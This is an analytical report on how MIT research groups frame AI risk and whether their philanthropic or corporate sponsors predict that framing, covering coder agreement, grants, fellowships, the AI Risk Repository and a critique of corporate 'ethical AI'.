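| Framing | Existential-risk | Trustworthy-AI (open to dispute) | Near-term-harm |

Careful coders could disagree about the adversarial training paper. One might see an ordinary reliability failure, in which developers want a model to behave well and it doesn't. Another might choose existential-risk because of the word "persistent", since people who fear loss of control worry about models that keep a harmful behavior despite efforts to train it away. A third might take "harmful" to mean abusive or discriminatory output and choose near-term-harm. The first reading fits the rule best, since the title mentions neither loss of control nor an injured person, but a single sentence in the abstract could change that. A code based only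 on a title should therefore be provisional.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Because such cases are common, two people should code every paper independently. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of papers that they code the same way. This can be misleading, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

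A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 40 papers into "existential-risk" and "other":

| | Coder B: existential-risk | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: existential-risk | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Coder A: other | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 34 of the 40 papers, or 85%: they both label 8 "existential-risk" and 26 "other". To calculate chance agreement, we assume that each coder keeps the same totals but assigns the labels at random. Both would then choose "existential-risk" with probability 12/40 × 10/40 = 0.075 and "other" with probability 28/40 × 30/40 = 0.525. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and κ = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. On a widely used scale, this is substantial agreement (0.61 to 0.80), just above moderate (0.41 to 0.60).

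The same 85% agreement can correspond to a much lower kappa. Silva had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was a real aim of each paper or just a side note. They agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers passed and so the models would often have agreed by chance. Agreement could easily be high and kappa low at MIT too, if few papers use the existential-risk framing. If a careful coder finds two such papers among 40, a second coder who marks every paper "other" will agree with the first 95% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

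For this reason, published kappas are worth rechecking. Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of their language model's decisions by hand and report "a Cohen's kappa of .925" between the two human annotators, who agreed on 111. But 111 ÷ 120 is 0.925, so the reported figure is the raw agreement rate, not corrected for chance. If the annotators accepted about half of the papers, as the model did overall, the true kappa would be around 0.85, which is still high. The check also concerned whether a paper belonged in the study, which is easier to judge than what danger its authors have in mind.

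Coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far papers engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own, and then scored a sample themselves. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures better show how clear the scoring rule was, because the later scores were no longer independent. Only one person coded the risks and remedies, the part most relevant here, so the study has no kappa for them.

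For MIT papers, it makes sense to calculate kappa separately for the danger, the people and the remedy. If kappa is low for one of them, its instruction needs rewriting, and the coders can then try the new version on fresh papers. A high kappa does not prove that the codes are right, because both coders may share a mistaken assumption.

### Web pages, talks and signed statements

Papers are good evidence because they are dated, numerous and fairly similar in form. But they often omit researchers' motives, which other sources can help identify.

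A group's web page usually describes the purpose of its work as a whole. Tegmark's group, for example, names loss of control as a danger on its page. But the Algorithmic Alignment Group introduces itself with "Researching frameworks for human-aligned AI", which doesn't specify a danger and so would be classified as "not stated". Groups also write these pages partly to attract students and donors, and rarely date them.

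Professors sometimes rank the dangers of AI in talks and interviews, but seldom in papers. In a 2023 interview with the news program Democracy Now!, which Silva quotes, Tegmark was asked about harms such as biometric surveillance and said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". This shows which danger Tegmark considered the main one at the time. It is weaker evidence about the students in his group, who may have joined for other reasons. An interviewer's question can also prompt a comparison that the speaker would not have volunteered.

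Some MIT researchers have signed statements on AI risk. Each statement has a fixed text and a known date, which allows a direct comparison between people. However, a signature shows only that someone accepted the text. A researcher can agree that extinction is a serious risk and still work only on hospital software. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, since the person may never have seen the statement or may avoid signing anything.

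Grant proposals are unsuitable for classifying how researchers frame AI risk, even though applicants have to explain in them why their work matters. Applicants write each proposal for a particular sponsor, so it will almost always match that sponsor's priorities.

Each kind of evidence should have its own column in the record. A professor might warn of extinction in interviews but publish papers that are coded as trustworthy-AI. An average of the two would not accurately describe either one, and the sponsor may predict one but not the other.

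## Groups paid by catastrophic-risk philanthropy

Some sponsors write the framing they want into the terms of their awards. The Future of Life Institute, for example, supports PhD students and postdocs through its Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety. (Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is a major donor to the institute.) The institute's lists of fellows include two people at MIT: Stephen Casper, a PhD student in the class of 2022, and Peter Park, a postdoc in the class of 2023.

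### What the fellowship asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically" reduces humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. Its definition of existential safety research includes analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and technical research that, if successful, could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels.

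The definition depends more on a project's purpose than on its method. Research on how models work internally qualifies only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system might cause an existential catastrophe in unfamiliar situations. The institute describes some other work as valuable but outside the fellowship's scope unless it belongs to "a coherent plan" for reducing existential risk. Examples include preventing self-driving cars from crashing and preventing software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race.

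These two examples fit the trustworthy-AI and near-term-harm framings fairly well, so in practice an applicant has to adopt the existential-risk framing or connect the project to it. Suppose a student wants to build a tool that detects hidden reliance on race in a model that predicts reoffending. The project would fall outside the definition if its purpose were fair sentencing, but it could qualify if the student planned to adapt the tool to catch advanced AI systems that hide their goals, even though the first year's work might be identical. The resulting paper might mention only one of these purposes, which may not be the one in the application.

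Fellows must also confirm that they know the institute considers it harmful for humanity if they join a company that is racing to build AI at least as capable as people without pushing for strong, binding regulation, even if they work on safety there. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Fellows agree that if they join such a company within two years of finishing, they will donate half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and the institute both accept. Someone earning $300,000 a year would donate $12,500 a month. The pledge does not specify when the payments end.

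The institute's stated aim is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". The pledge reduces one conflict, since a fellow who hopes for a well-paid job at OpenAI has a reason to go easy on it. But it also creates a large financial penalty for disagreeing with the institute about which companies are acceptable employers. People who expect to work at a company the institute considers unacceptable will probably apply elsewhere. This could make researchers funded by philanthropy and those funded by companies look sharply divided even if the fellowship never changed anyone's opinion.

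Casper cannot have agreed to the current wording at the start of the fellowship, because xAI did not exist until 2023. The institute took no new applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the program's direction, and it has not said when applications will reopen.

### Max Tegmark's group

Tegmark leads an MIT research group and is also a co-founder and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which wrote these terms. However, the research group's best-documented philanthropic money came from Jaan Tallinn, who decided on it personally.

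In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round for two funders, Tallinn and the institute. Six recommenders estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then let them take turns allocating the budget according to those estimates, which they revised after discussing the results. The final recommendation for Tegmark's group was $223,000. But Tallinn had awarded the group $1 million before the round ended, and that award replaced the recommended sum, so the group was due $1 million in total. The institute gave the group nothing in that round.

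The fund lists the grant's purpose as "General Support" and names no topic. Tallinn may not have needed to specify one, because he had co-founded the institute with Tegmark about a decade earlier. The grant is good evidence that Tallinn and Tegmark share a concern, but it would be hard to argue that the money created it.

Tegmark's description of the danger matches this funding. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Max Tegmark*, he expects AI to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". The MIT group uses tools from physics and information theory to turn neural networks that no one understands into systems that people can inspect. Earlier applications included software that discovers formulas and hidden symmetries in data, which few readers would connect with extinction risk.

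The group's recent papers don't all describe the same danger. Engels and colleagues discuss loss of control over superhuman AI at the end of their paper, yet acknowledge only money from the National Science Foundation. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) focus on faulty software in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Their examples include the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which disrupted 8.5 million devices and affected airlines, hospitals and banks.

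Their remedy is "vericoding", in which a language model writes a program together with a proof that the program does what it should. It works as follows:

1. A person or another program supplies a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. For example, a function that adds two binary numbers must return a valid binary number whose value is the sum of the other two.
2. The model writes the code and the proof.
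3. A proof checker accepts or rejects the result.
4. If the checker rejects it, the model sees the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three programming languages and tested nine language models from 2025 on most of them. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A valid proof does not guarantee a useful program, because the specification may be wrong. In a sample of successful solutions that the team inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from the original language.

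This paper clearly counts as trustworthy AI under the coding rule, because the danger is buggy code, the people at risk are those who rely on systems running it, and the remedy is better engineering. It also fits Tegmark's larger argument. Someone who would trust a superintelligence only with a proof that it is beneficial needs machines that can produce proofs about software. They would also need a correct specification of "beneficial", which is much harder to write than one for adding binary numbers.

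The paper's acknowledgement thanks one person for contributing specifications and names no funder, but eight of the 13 authors work at the Beneficial AI Foundation, which helps the Future of Life Institute run the Buterin fellowships. The other five, including Tegmark, are at MIT.

These two papers reverse the expected pairing of funder and topic. The one about losing control credits a government science agency, while the one about ordinary software faults has authors at a foundation close to Tegmark's institute. Two papers can't establish how often this happens, and general support from a donor like Tallinn can pay for people and computing without appearing in every acknowledgement. But they show that even when a group's main donor matches its public mission, the funding and topic of an individual paper may not match.

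### Neil Thompson's FutureTech

Neil Thompson directs FutureTech, an MIT group that studies the economics of computing. The group says its purpose is to identify the trends that drive progress in computing and AI, and to study how they support science and "economic prosperity". Since this description doesn't specify a danger, a coder would have to classify it as "not stated".

FutureTech has nevertheless received much more from catastrophic-risk philanthropy than Tegmark's group is known to have received. Open Philanthropy made four awards to support Thompson's research:

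| Date | Amount | Period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $550,688 | Not stated | Grant |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | Four years | Grant |
| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | Four years | Grant |
| 2025 | $3,600,000 | Not stated | Gift |
| **Total** | **$20,339,360** | | |

The 2022 award was by far the largest, and Open Philanthropy expected Thompson to use it to hire staff and expand the lab. If the payments were spread evenly, the second and third awards together provided about $4 million a year while they overlapped. That is about 400 times the yearly value of the $30,000 grant that Open Philanthropy made through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to support Hadfield-Menell's group. In 2025 Open Philanthropy called its award a gift, which usually gives the recipient more freedom.

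All four awards fall under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The only other MIT award in that category on Open Philanthropy's list is $1.43 million for Aleksander Madry's research on adversarial robustness. FutureTech therefore received 93% of the money the list shows going directly to MIT for AI risk. But Open Philanthropy described the purpose of Thompson's awards, and did so again in 2023, as "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing", without mentioning extinction or loss of control.

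Besides Open Philanthropy, FutureTech's page lists as sponsors the National Science Foundation, the consulting firm Accenture, IBM, the Air Force's AI accelerator at MIT and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The page gives no amounts, so one can't calculate Open Philanthropy's share of the budget, although $20 million is a large sum for a university research group.

### A dispute about the label

The mismatch between the funder's category and the research led to an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, posted in July 2024, the pseudonymous user defun (2024) questioned the first three awards. defun cited Thompson's work on the computing needs of deep learning and on the cost of computer vision systems, and argued that the computer vision work seemed irrelevant to existential risk.

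Peter Slattery, who disclosed an affiliation with FutureTech, replied that these "were not 'AI Safety' grants" but grants for studying trends in AI and computing, which Slattery considered important for reducing existential risk, among other things. Slattery also objected that the post judged the awards by two papers that Open Philanthropy had not funded, and that much of the funded work might not have appeared yet. In response, defun argued that it was fair to call the awards AI safety grants because Open Philanthropy itself had placed them under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

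Other users defended the research on its merits. One argued that economic studies of automation help policymakers and academics prepare for very rapid growth or a major shift of power toward AI systems, either of which could contribute to existential risk. The same user thought AI forecasting specialists would learn little from the computer vision paper. Another user was surprised by the size of the later awards.

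Slattery and defun were largely talking about different things. The category reflects why Open Philanthropy wanted to fund the work, while the stated purpose describes what Thompson's group agreed to study. A philanthropy can fund a forecast of computing trends because it fears a catastrophe, even if the economists making the forecast are mainly interested in productivity. The money therefore counts as catastrophic-risk philanthropy, but it does not show that FutureTech uses the existential-risk framing. The criticism evidently did not stop Open Philanthropy, which made the $3.6 million gift the following year.

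### The AI Risk Repository

One FutureTech project deals with risk directly. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists of AI risks in a single database. The March 2026 version of the paper, published in *Patterns*, describes 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Some of the project's web pages still give intermediate figures, such as "more than 1,600" risks.

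To build the database, Slattery and colleagues searched for documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks. They found 17,288 records and kept 43 documents after screening, which included a check of references and suggestions from experts. They later added 31 more based on recommendations. They copied each risk description from its source and then classified the risk in two ways.

The first classification concerns causes: whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. AI systems were the cause in 42% of the risks and people in 38%. In the rest, the cause was a combination of the two or was unclear. The second classification sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains, which divide into 24 smaller groups. Matching the domains to the three framings requires some judgment:

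| Domain | Examples | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment by race or gender; hateful content | Near-term-harm |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data; attacks on AI systems | Near-term-harm and trustworthy-AI |
| Misinformation | False answers; loss of a shared view of reality | Trustworthy-AI and near-term-harm |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Scams; surveillance; weapons of mass harm | Near-term-harm, with some existential-risk |
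| Human-computer interaction | Unsafe reliance on AI; loss of human autonomy | Trustworthy-AI and near-term-harm |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Worse jobs; concentrated power; energy use | Near-term-harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI that pursues its own goals; unreliable or opaque systems | Existential-risk and trustworthy-AI |

The last domain groups AI systems that seek power with those that fail on unusual inputs. Roytburg and Miller's "safety" category has the same problem, but the domain's smaller groups separate the two risks.

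Coefficient Giving funded the work, but Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had "no role in the design, collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting" of the data. If true, this rules out direct control over the database's contents, but it doesn't show why Coefficient Giving chose to fund the project or whether the researchers considered its interests.

The history of the seven domains offers some further evidence. Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and others. It had six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use, but none for AI systems that act against human goals. The team added the seventh domain when many risks in the collected documents did not fit. This domain is the closest to the sponsor's concerns, but more than three quarters of the documents discuss risks in it, so a catalogue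 without it would have been clearly incomplete. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, which are further from the sponsor's usual concerns, are about as common in the documents.

The classification of causes began with work from a different part of the field, a 2016 paper on how AI might become dangerous by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warning about existential risk. Slattery and colleagues changed both schemes several times as they tried to fit the risks into them. Usually only one person classified each risk, and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices, so the percentages are only approximate.

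Of the ten authors, Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, Casper holds a fellowship from the institute, and two others work at Harmony Intelligence, which evaluates AI risks. The repository still includes discrimination, privacy and poor working conditions.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the FutureTech team that maintains the repository, describes its subject as harms ranging "from discrimination and privacy loss to systemic and catastrophic risks". It also tracks incidents in which AI has caused harm. In April 2026, the team and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expanded a project that records the risks addressed in more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

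The repository is much closer to the funder's interest in risk than FutureTech's economic research is, but it covers much more than existential risk. Coefficient Giving's funding may have led FutureTech to study risk, but the group's publications do not show that it led them to focus on extinction.

### Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group

Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group has several ties to the same funders, though most of the amounts are small or unknown. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Hadfield-Menell as a recipient under "Truthful and honest AI", one of several research directions in a $14.5 million program. It names 24 recipients without individual amounts. An equal split would have been about $600,000 each, but the actual awards may have differed widely, and the list may be incomplete.

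Like the Berkeley grant, this award is missing from Open Philanthropy's seven MIT entries. On the page for the Berkeley grant, Open Philanthropy says the group studies how people and AI systems interact, with topics such as "value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging, and policy". Only the focus area, again "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", suggests a concern with catastrophe. As with FutureTech, the funder is more specific about the danger in its category than in its description of the research.

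Casper's fellowship may matter more than the Berkeley grant. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover a student's tuition and fees for five years and provide a stipend of $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research expenses. The stipends alone come to $200,000, almost seven times the Berkeley grant. Casper has also co-written 11 of the 14 papers that the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists for 2024 and 2025.

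The institute lists three of Casper's papers as results of the fellowship program. They cover finding harmful behavior in language models, bypassing models' safeguards by having the models adopt a persona, and the limits of training models on human feedback. All three could plausibly help reduce existential risk, but their titles do not mention it. The papers would seem to fit equally well in a program on reliable software.

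The 2025 papers cover a wider range of subjects. Casper and Hadfield-Menell both co-wrote the one on deepfake abuse. Casper's fellowship began in 2022 and can last five years, so the institute was probably still funding him when the paper came out. On its face, deepfake abuse is no closer to the institute's definition of existential safety than racial bias in reoffending predictions is.

There are at least two possible explanations for this. The institute may give its fellows freedom once it has selected them, as many fellowships do, or the paper may belong to a broader plan. Another of the group's 2025 papers, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, is about models that anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot shut off access to such a model when someone uses it to make abusive videos, and could not do so if someone used it to help build a weapon. Research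 on preventing the videos might also help prevent the use of these models for weapons. Either way, the fellowship has not confined Casper to papers about extinction.

None of the group's eight paper titles from 2025 mentions extinction or loss of control. The title about deepfakes names a near-term harm, and one about unreliable tests of models' cultural values is close to the trustworthy-AI framing. The other six, including the one on open-weight models, don't specify a danger. The full texts might well show more concern about catastrophe, but the titles don't suggest that the group describes all its work in its philanthropic sponsors' terms.

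The group also works with Tegmark. In 2024 Casper, Hadfield-Menell, Tegmark and others published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* at a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and read its answers. People worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction can both support that demand. Anyone assigning papers to groups would have to count this one for both, even though the groups have different sponsors and describe their missions differently.

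### Grants that name the danger

For some awards, the purpose of the grant explains why the funding matches the framing. Open Philanthropy gave MIT $85,000 so that the writer Michael Specter could develop courses, and it classified the award under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". "Capacity building" here means increasing the number of people who know about these risks and might work on them. The category covers all kinds of catastrophes, including pandemics, so the classification alone does not show how much of the teaching concerned AI.

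A course about catastrophic risk will naturally present catastrophe as the main danger, so its framing shouldn't count as evidence that funding source predicts framing. But the course does affect which ideas students encounter. A student may later join a research group and apply to a like-minded sponsor, and that group's funding record would not include the original $85,000 grant.

Student organisations can have a similar effect. The student group MIT AI Alignment is named for its subject, so even money for its general activities supports a particular concern. Open Philanthropy's seven MIT entries do not include the group. Grants for courses and student groups are relevant to how philanthropy shapes discussion at MIT, but they should be excluded from a test of whether sponsors predict researchers' framings.

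### Where money and framing match

Among the research groups, Tegmark's most clearly frames AI risk as its funder does. Its largest known donor and its professor both worry about losing control of AI, and the group presents this as the danger on its home page. The match is weaker in individual papers, such as the work on buggy software.

Hadfield-Menell's group only partly matches its funders in how it frames AI risk. The funders' categories and Casper's fellowship point to existential risk, but the group's own description names no particular danger and its papers include work on present-day abuse. FutureTech's economic research does not match its funder's main concern at all, and its AI Risk Repository covers that concern as one among many.

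The answer also depends on whether one counts groups or dollars. One of the three groups clearly shares its philanthropic sponsors' framing, which might suggest a modest pattern. But most of the traceable money went to researchers who do not present extinction or loss of control as the main danger, since the known awards to FutureTech total about 20 times Tallinn's grant to Tegmark's group.

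## Groups paid by companies and technology investors

The Future of Life Institute in effect requires its fellows to share its view of the danger from AI. IBM sets no such condition for the MIT researchers it pays, but it expects them to work with someone from IBM, so a project has to interest someone there before it can start. Investors who made their fortunes in technology have also paid for MIT research on AI ethics, and a member of one group they supported later accused the field of serving the industry.

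### IBM's $240 million

In September 2017 IBM announced a ten-year, $240 million investment in a joint AI laboratory with MIT, according to *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*, from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Fortune (2017) reported that no single company had funded an entire laboratory at MIT before. Anantha Chandrakasan, then MIT's dean of engineering, told the magazine that researchers could choose the technology that suited their work and did not have to use IBM's.

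MIT's research groups received less than the $240 million. That sum averages $24 million a year, but in the academic year 2020–21 the lab spent $9.4 million, including $8.1 million on research in MIT departments, according to an annual report from what is now the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. IBM probably spent much of the rest on its own staff, since about 60 of its researchers worked on the projects. More than 100 MIT principal investigators were active in the lab that year, so they received an average of less than $81,000 each, which might pay for one doctoral student. Few of them could have depended on IBM as heavily as FutureTech could depend on Open Philanthropy.

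By 2021 the lab had raised another $30 million from seven corporate members, including Samsung, Wells Fargo, Boston Scientific and the gas producer Woodside. Each member got between one and five sponsored projects and opportunities to meet students. The members wanted AI for their own businesses. Woodside, for instance, hoped to develop a "plant auto-pilot" for producing liquefied natural gas.

In its first four years, the lab funded 125 of more than 330 proposals, or about 38%. Experts from MIT and IBM reviewed each proposal, and a steering committee discussed them. The committee that took over in 2020–21 had equal numbers from MIT and IBM. The lab then ranked the proposals, and its two chairs, one from each institution, made the final decisions.

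The successor lab also filters proposals before anyone reviews them. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* (2026) requires every project to have a lead researcher from each institution, and professors who need an IBM partner can ask an IBM scientist to help find one. The budget is $150,000 to $300,000 for one year. Applicants must set out milestones, and past recipients of the lab's awards must report the results, such as papers or patents.

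For example, a professor who wants to show that banks should stop using a certain kind of lending software can't submit the proposal unless someone at IBM wants to lead it. The project can therefore fail without IBM rejecting it. A professor who foresees this may never ask, and the lab would then have no record of the idea. The one-year term adds some pressure, because anyone who wants to continue soon needs IBM's agreement again.

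### How the lab describes risk

A recent paper from the lab shows the kind of danger it tends to study. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, look at language models that are confident and wrong. One common way to check an answer is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This fails when the model repeats the same mistake, so Hamidieh and colleagues also compare its answers with those of other models:

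1. They put the question several times to the model they are checking and to models of similar size from other companies.
2. They measure how similar the first model's answers are to each other in meaning. The *aleatoric uncertainty* is 1 minus the average similarity.
3. They measure how similar its answers are to those of the other models. The *total uncertainty* is 1 minus that average.
4. They subtract the aleatoric from the total uncertainty. The remainder, the *epistemic uncertainty*, indicates how far one should doubt the choice of model.

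Suppose a model gives the same wrong drug dose every time. If two answers score 1 when they mean the same thing and 0 when they don't, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0, so the usual check doesn't flag the error. But if three quarters of the other models' answers give a different dose, the total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it epistemic, and a user can be warned. Across ten tasks and five models, including IBM's Granite, total uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones better than the usual check did with the same number of answers. It helped most on questions with a single correct answer.

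MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* says the Watson lab partly funded the work and warns of "devastating consequences" if people in health care or finance trust a wrong answer. Under the coding rule, the article clearly uses the trustworthy-AI framing, and it presents better measurement as the remedy.

Other work at the lab describes the danger in much the same way, and often connects it to sales. *Charting the future of AI, from safer answers to faster thinking*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, begins with the point that people adopt new tools when they see them as reliable, accessible and worth the cost. It describes five students' projects from the lab's 2025 summer program. One student, Andrey Bryutkin, worked on "probes", which are small networks that flag untrustworthy answers from a larger model.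 He looked for ways to tell when the probe itself is unreliable. According to the article, better probes are especially important for applications like IBM's Granite Guardian models.

IBM's research overview divides its work on trustworthy AI in a similar way, with headings for testing, adversarial robustness and privacy, explainability, and fairness, accountability and transparency. The testing tools are meant to make AI systems reliable and help them "optimize business processes". The joint lab's *Trustworthy Computing* page lists nine items, at least two of them about overconfident models. Its *AI Fairness* page includes a method for training language models to "self-detoxify" what they write. The same method appears in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Newsletter April 2025* (2025). The *Ethics* page lists only three items, one of them about a cheaper and safer substitute for real data in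 training vision systems.

IBM does address discrimination. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM in 2020, describe methods for reducing "unwanted discrimination against protected groups and individuals" and say that IBM was the first vendor to address bias in a real product. They also describe AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit for finding and reducing bias in machine learning. Discrimination fits the near-term-harm framing, but the remedy is software that lets a customer keep using the system. Coding only the danger would miss the remedy, which is the most characteristic part of IBM's approach.

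The lab's stated interests also seem to have narrowed. In 2021 its goals still included exploring "the economic and ethical implications of AI on society". MIT and IBM set no such goal when they jointly announced the successor lab in April 2026. The closest they came was to mention business systems for which "reliability, transparency, and trust are essential". They also didn't say how much IBM will pay. The news for July to September 2026 that the new lab features on *AI, algorithms, and quantum for real-world impact* covers faster robots, 3D modelling and more precise surgery, among other topics. The only headline about safety is about the safety of surgical patients.

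Microsoft's partnership with MIT uses the same vocabulary as IBM's. *The Collaboration*, by MIT CSAIL and Microsoft Research, describes their joint work as research on trustworthy and robust AI, covering "safety & reliability, intelligibility, and accountability". Microsoft may contribute its researchers' time and not money, so this is weaker evidence about funding than the IBM lab, but it suggests that the vocabulary is common to the industry.

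### The Media Lab and the $27 million fund

The MIT Media Lab, which combines computing with design and the study of society, raises money from companies through membership fees instead. According to the MIT Media Lab's *FAQ*, members get access to research that is too costly or too "far out" for a company to do itself, and the lab's budget is about $45 million a year. Because many members contribute, each has less control over what the lab studies than IBM has over a project with an IBM co-leader.

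In 2017 the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society became the joint anchors of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* names five donors. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the fund in 2022 for the Miami Foundation and the donors, give amounts for four of them:

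| Donor | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group | 10 |
| Reid Hoffman | 10 |
| Knight Foundation | 5 |
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | 1 |
| **Total** | **26** |

The fifth donor in the announcement was Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group, who may have given the remaining $1 million. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, and Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. Money from these two founders made up more than three quarters of the $26 million. Unlike with IBM's funding, no company chose the projects or expected to use the results. But both men had made their fortunes in the industry whose products the fund would examine.

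Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, used the near-term-harm framing at the launch, saying that one critical challenge was to stop machines from learning and amplifying "the same human biases that plague society". But the fund's board also planned to invite Tegmark and Daniela Rus, the director of CSAIL, as expert advisers, so it evidently did not consider concern about superintelligence disqualifying.

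Between 2017 and 2022 the fund awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees for 42 projects, by three routes:

| Route | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the Media Lab and Berkman Klein | 5 | $14,482,436 |
| Grants to organisations that the director or the two anchors knew | 29 | $8,093,448 |
| Open competition on AI and the news | 7 | $750,000 |

About 62% of the money went to the two anchors, and only 3% went through an open competition. The Berkman Klein Center had said at the start that it was not planning an open call. According to Etulain and colleagues, the selection process was supposed to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formality. Choosing recipients through personal networks makes it likely that donors and recipients already agree. It also makes it hard to tell why they agree, because people in the same network may share a background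 as well as a view of AI.

### Ochigame's account of "ethical AI"

In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame accused the Media Lab of helping technology companies avoid regulation. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group and left in August 2019, immediately after Ito first apologised for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking. Ito later resigned as the lab's director.

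Ochigame argues that companies will accept voluntary promises, or mild laws that require technical adjustments, because neither reduces profits much, but that they oppose laws that restrict or ban a product. In Ochigame's view, research on "ethical AI" helps companies when it treats discrimination as a flaw that engineers can fix, because a product with a fixable flaw doesn't need to be banned.

Facial recognition is one of Ochigame's examples. By the end of 2019, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville had passed strict bans on it, while Microsoft was lobbying for weaker laws that would require tests for bias. Ochigame also counts IBM's AI Fairness 360 among corporate efforts to direct attention to technical adjustments.

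The most detailed evidence concerns software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. A California bill, S.B. 10, abolished cash bail but expanded the use of these scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. In November 2018 the staff of the Partnership on AI asked its academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill. Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind had founded the partnership in 2016, and MIT's Media Lab was a member.

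Ochigame and three colleagues at the Media Lab objected to the draft because their own research had led them to oppose the scores altogether. The scores typically rely on records of arrests and convictions, which reflect where police look for crime as well as who commits it, so a technically better model could still repeat the bias in those records. The partnership's draft listed minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly, such as valid data, user training and transparency. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that "better data sets" could solve.

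In December 2018 the four urged Ito to leave the partnership. Ito agreed with much of the criticism and wrote to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that the partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against the use of scores in pretrial bail decisions. But the lab stayed in the partnership. The partnership's final statement added that many experts thought no one could justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this addition a meek concession.

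Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was the partnership's founding co-chair, did not respond to Ochigame's requests for comment. Microsoft declined to comment. The article contains no response from MIT.

### Does the account hold up?

Ito's messages are the strongest part of the evidence, since a director has little reason to exaggerate the faults of an organisation his lab belongs to. They support the claim that the partnership weakened criticism of the scores, but are less clear about why. Ito told Ochigame's group that Suleyman had wanted the partnership to be much more substantive than "white washing" and that it had taken "the trajectory that these things take". If so, companies could have benefited from the weaker criticism without anyone having planned it.

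The case is also poorly suited to showing that companies were protecting their profits. Ochigame acknowledges that none of the partnership's major companies sold scores for pretrial decisions, and argues that this made the concession about hearings easier to offer. That may be true, but it means the dispute can't show how the companies would have behaved if their own products had been at stake. They could still have had an indirect interest, since a ban on one kind of software might have encouraged bans on others.

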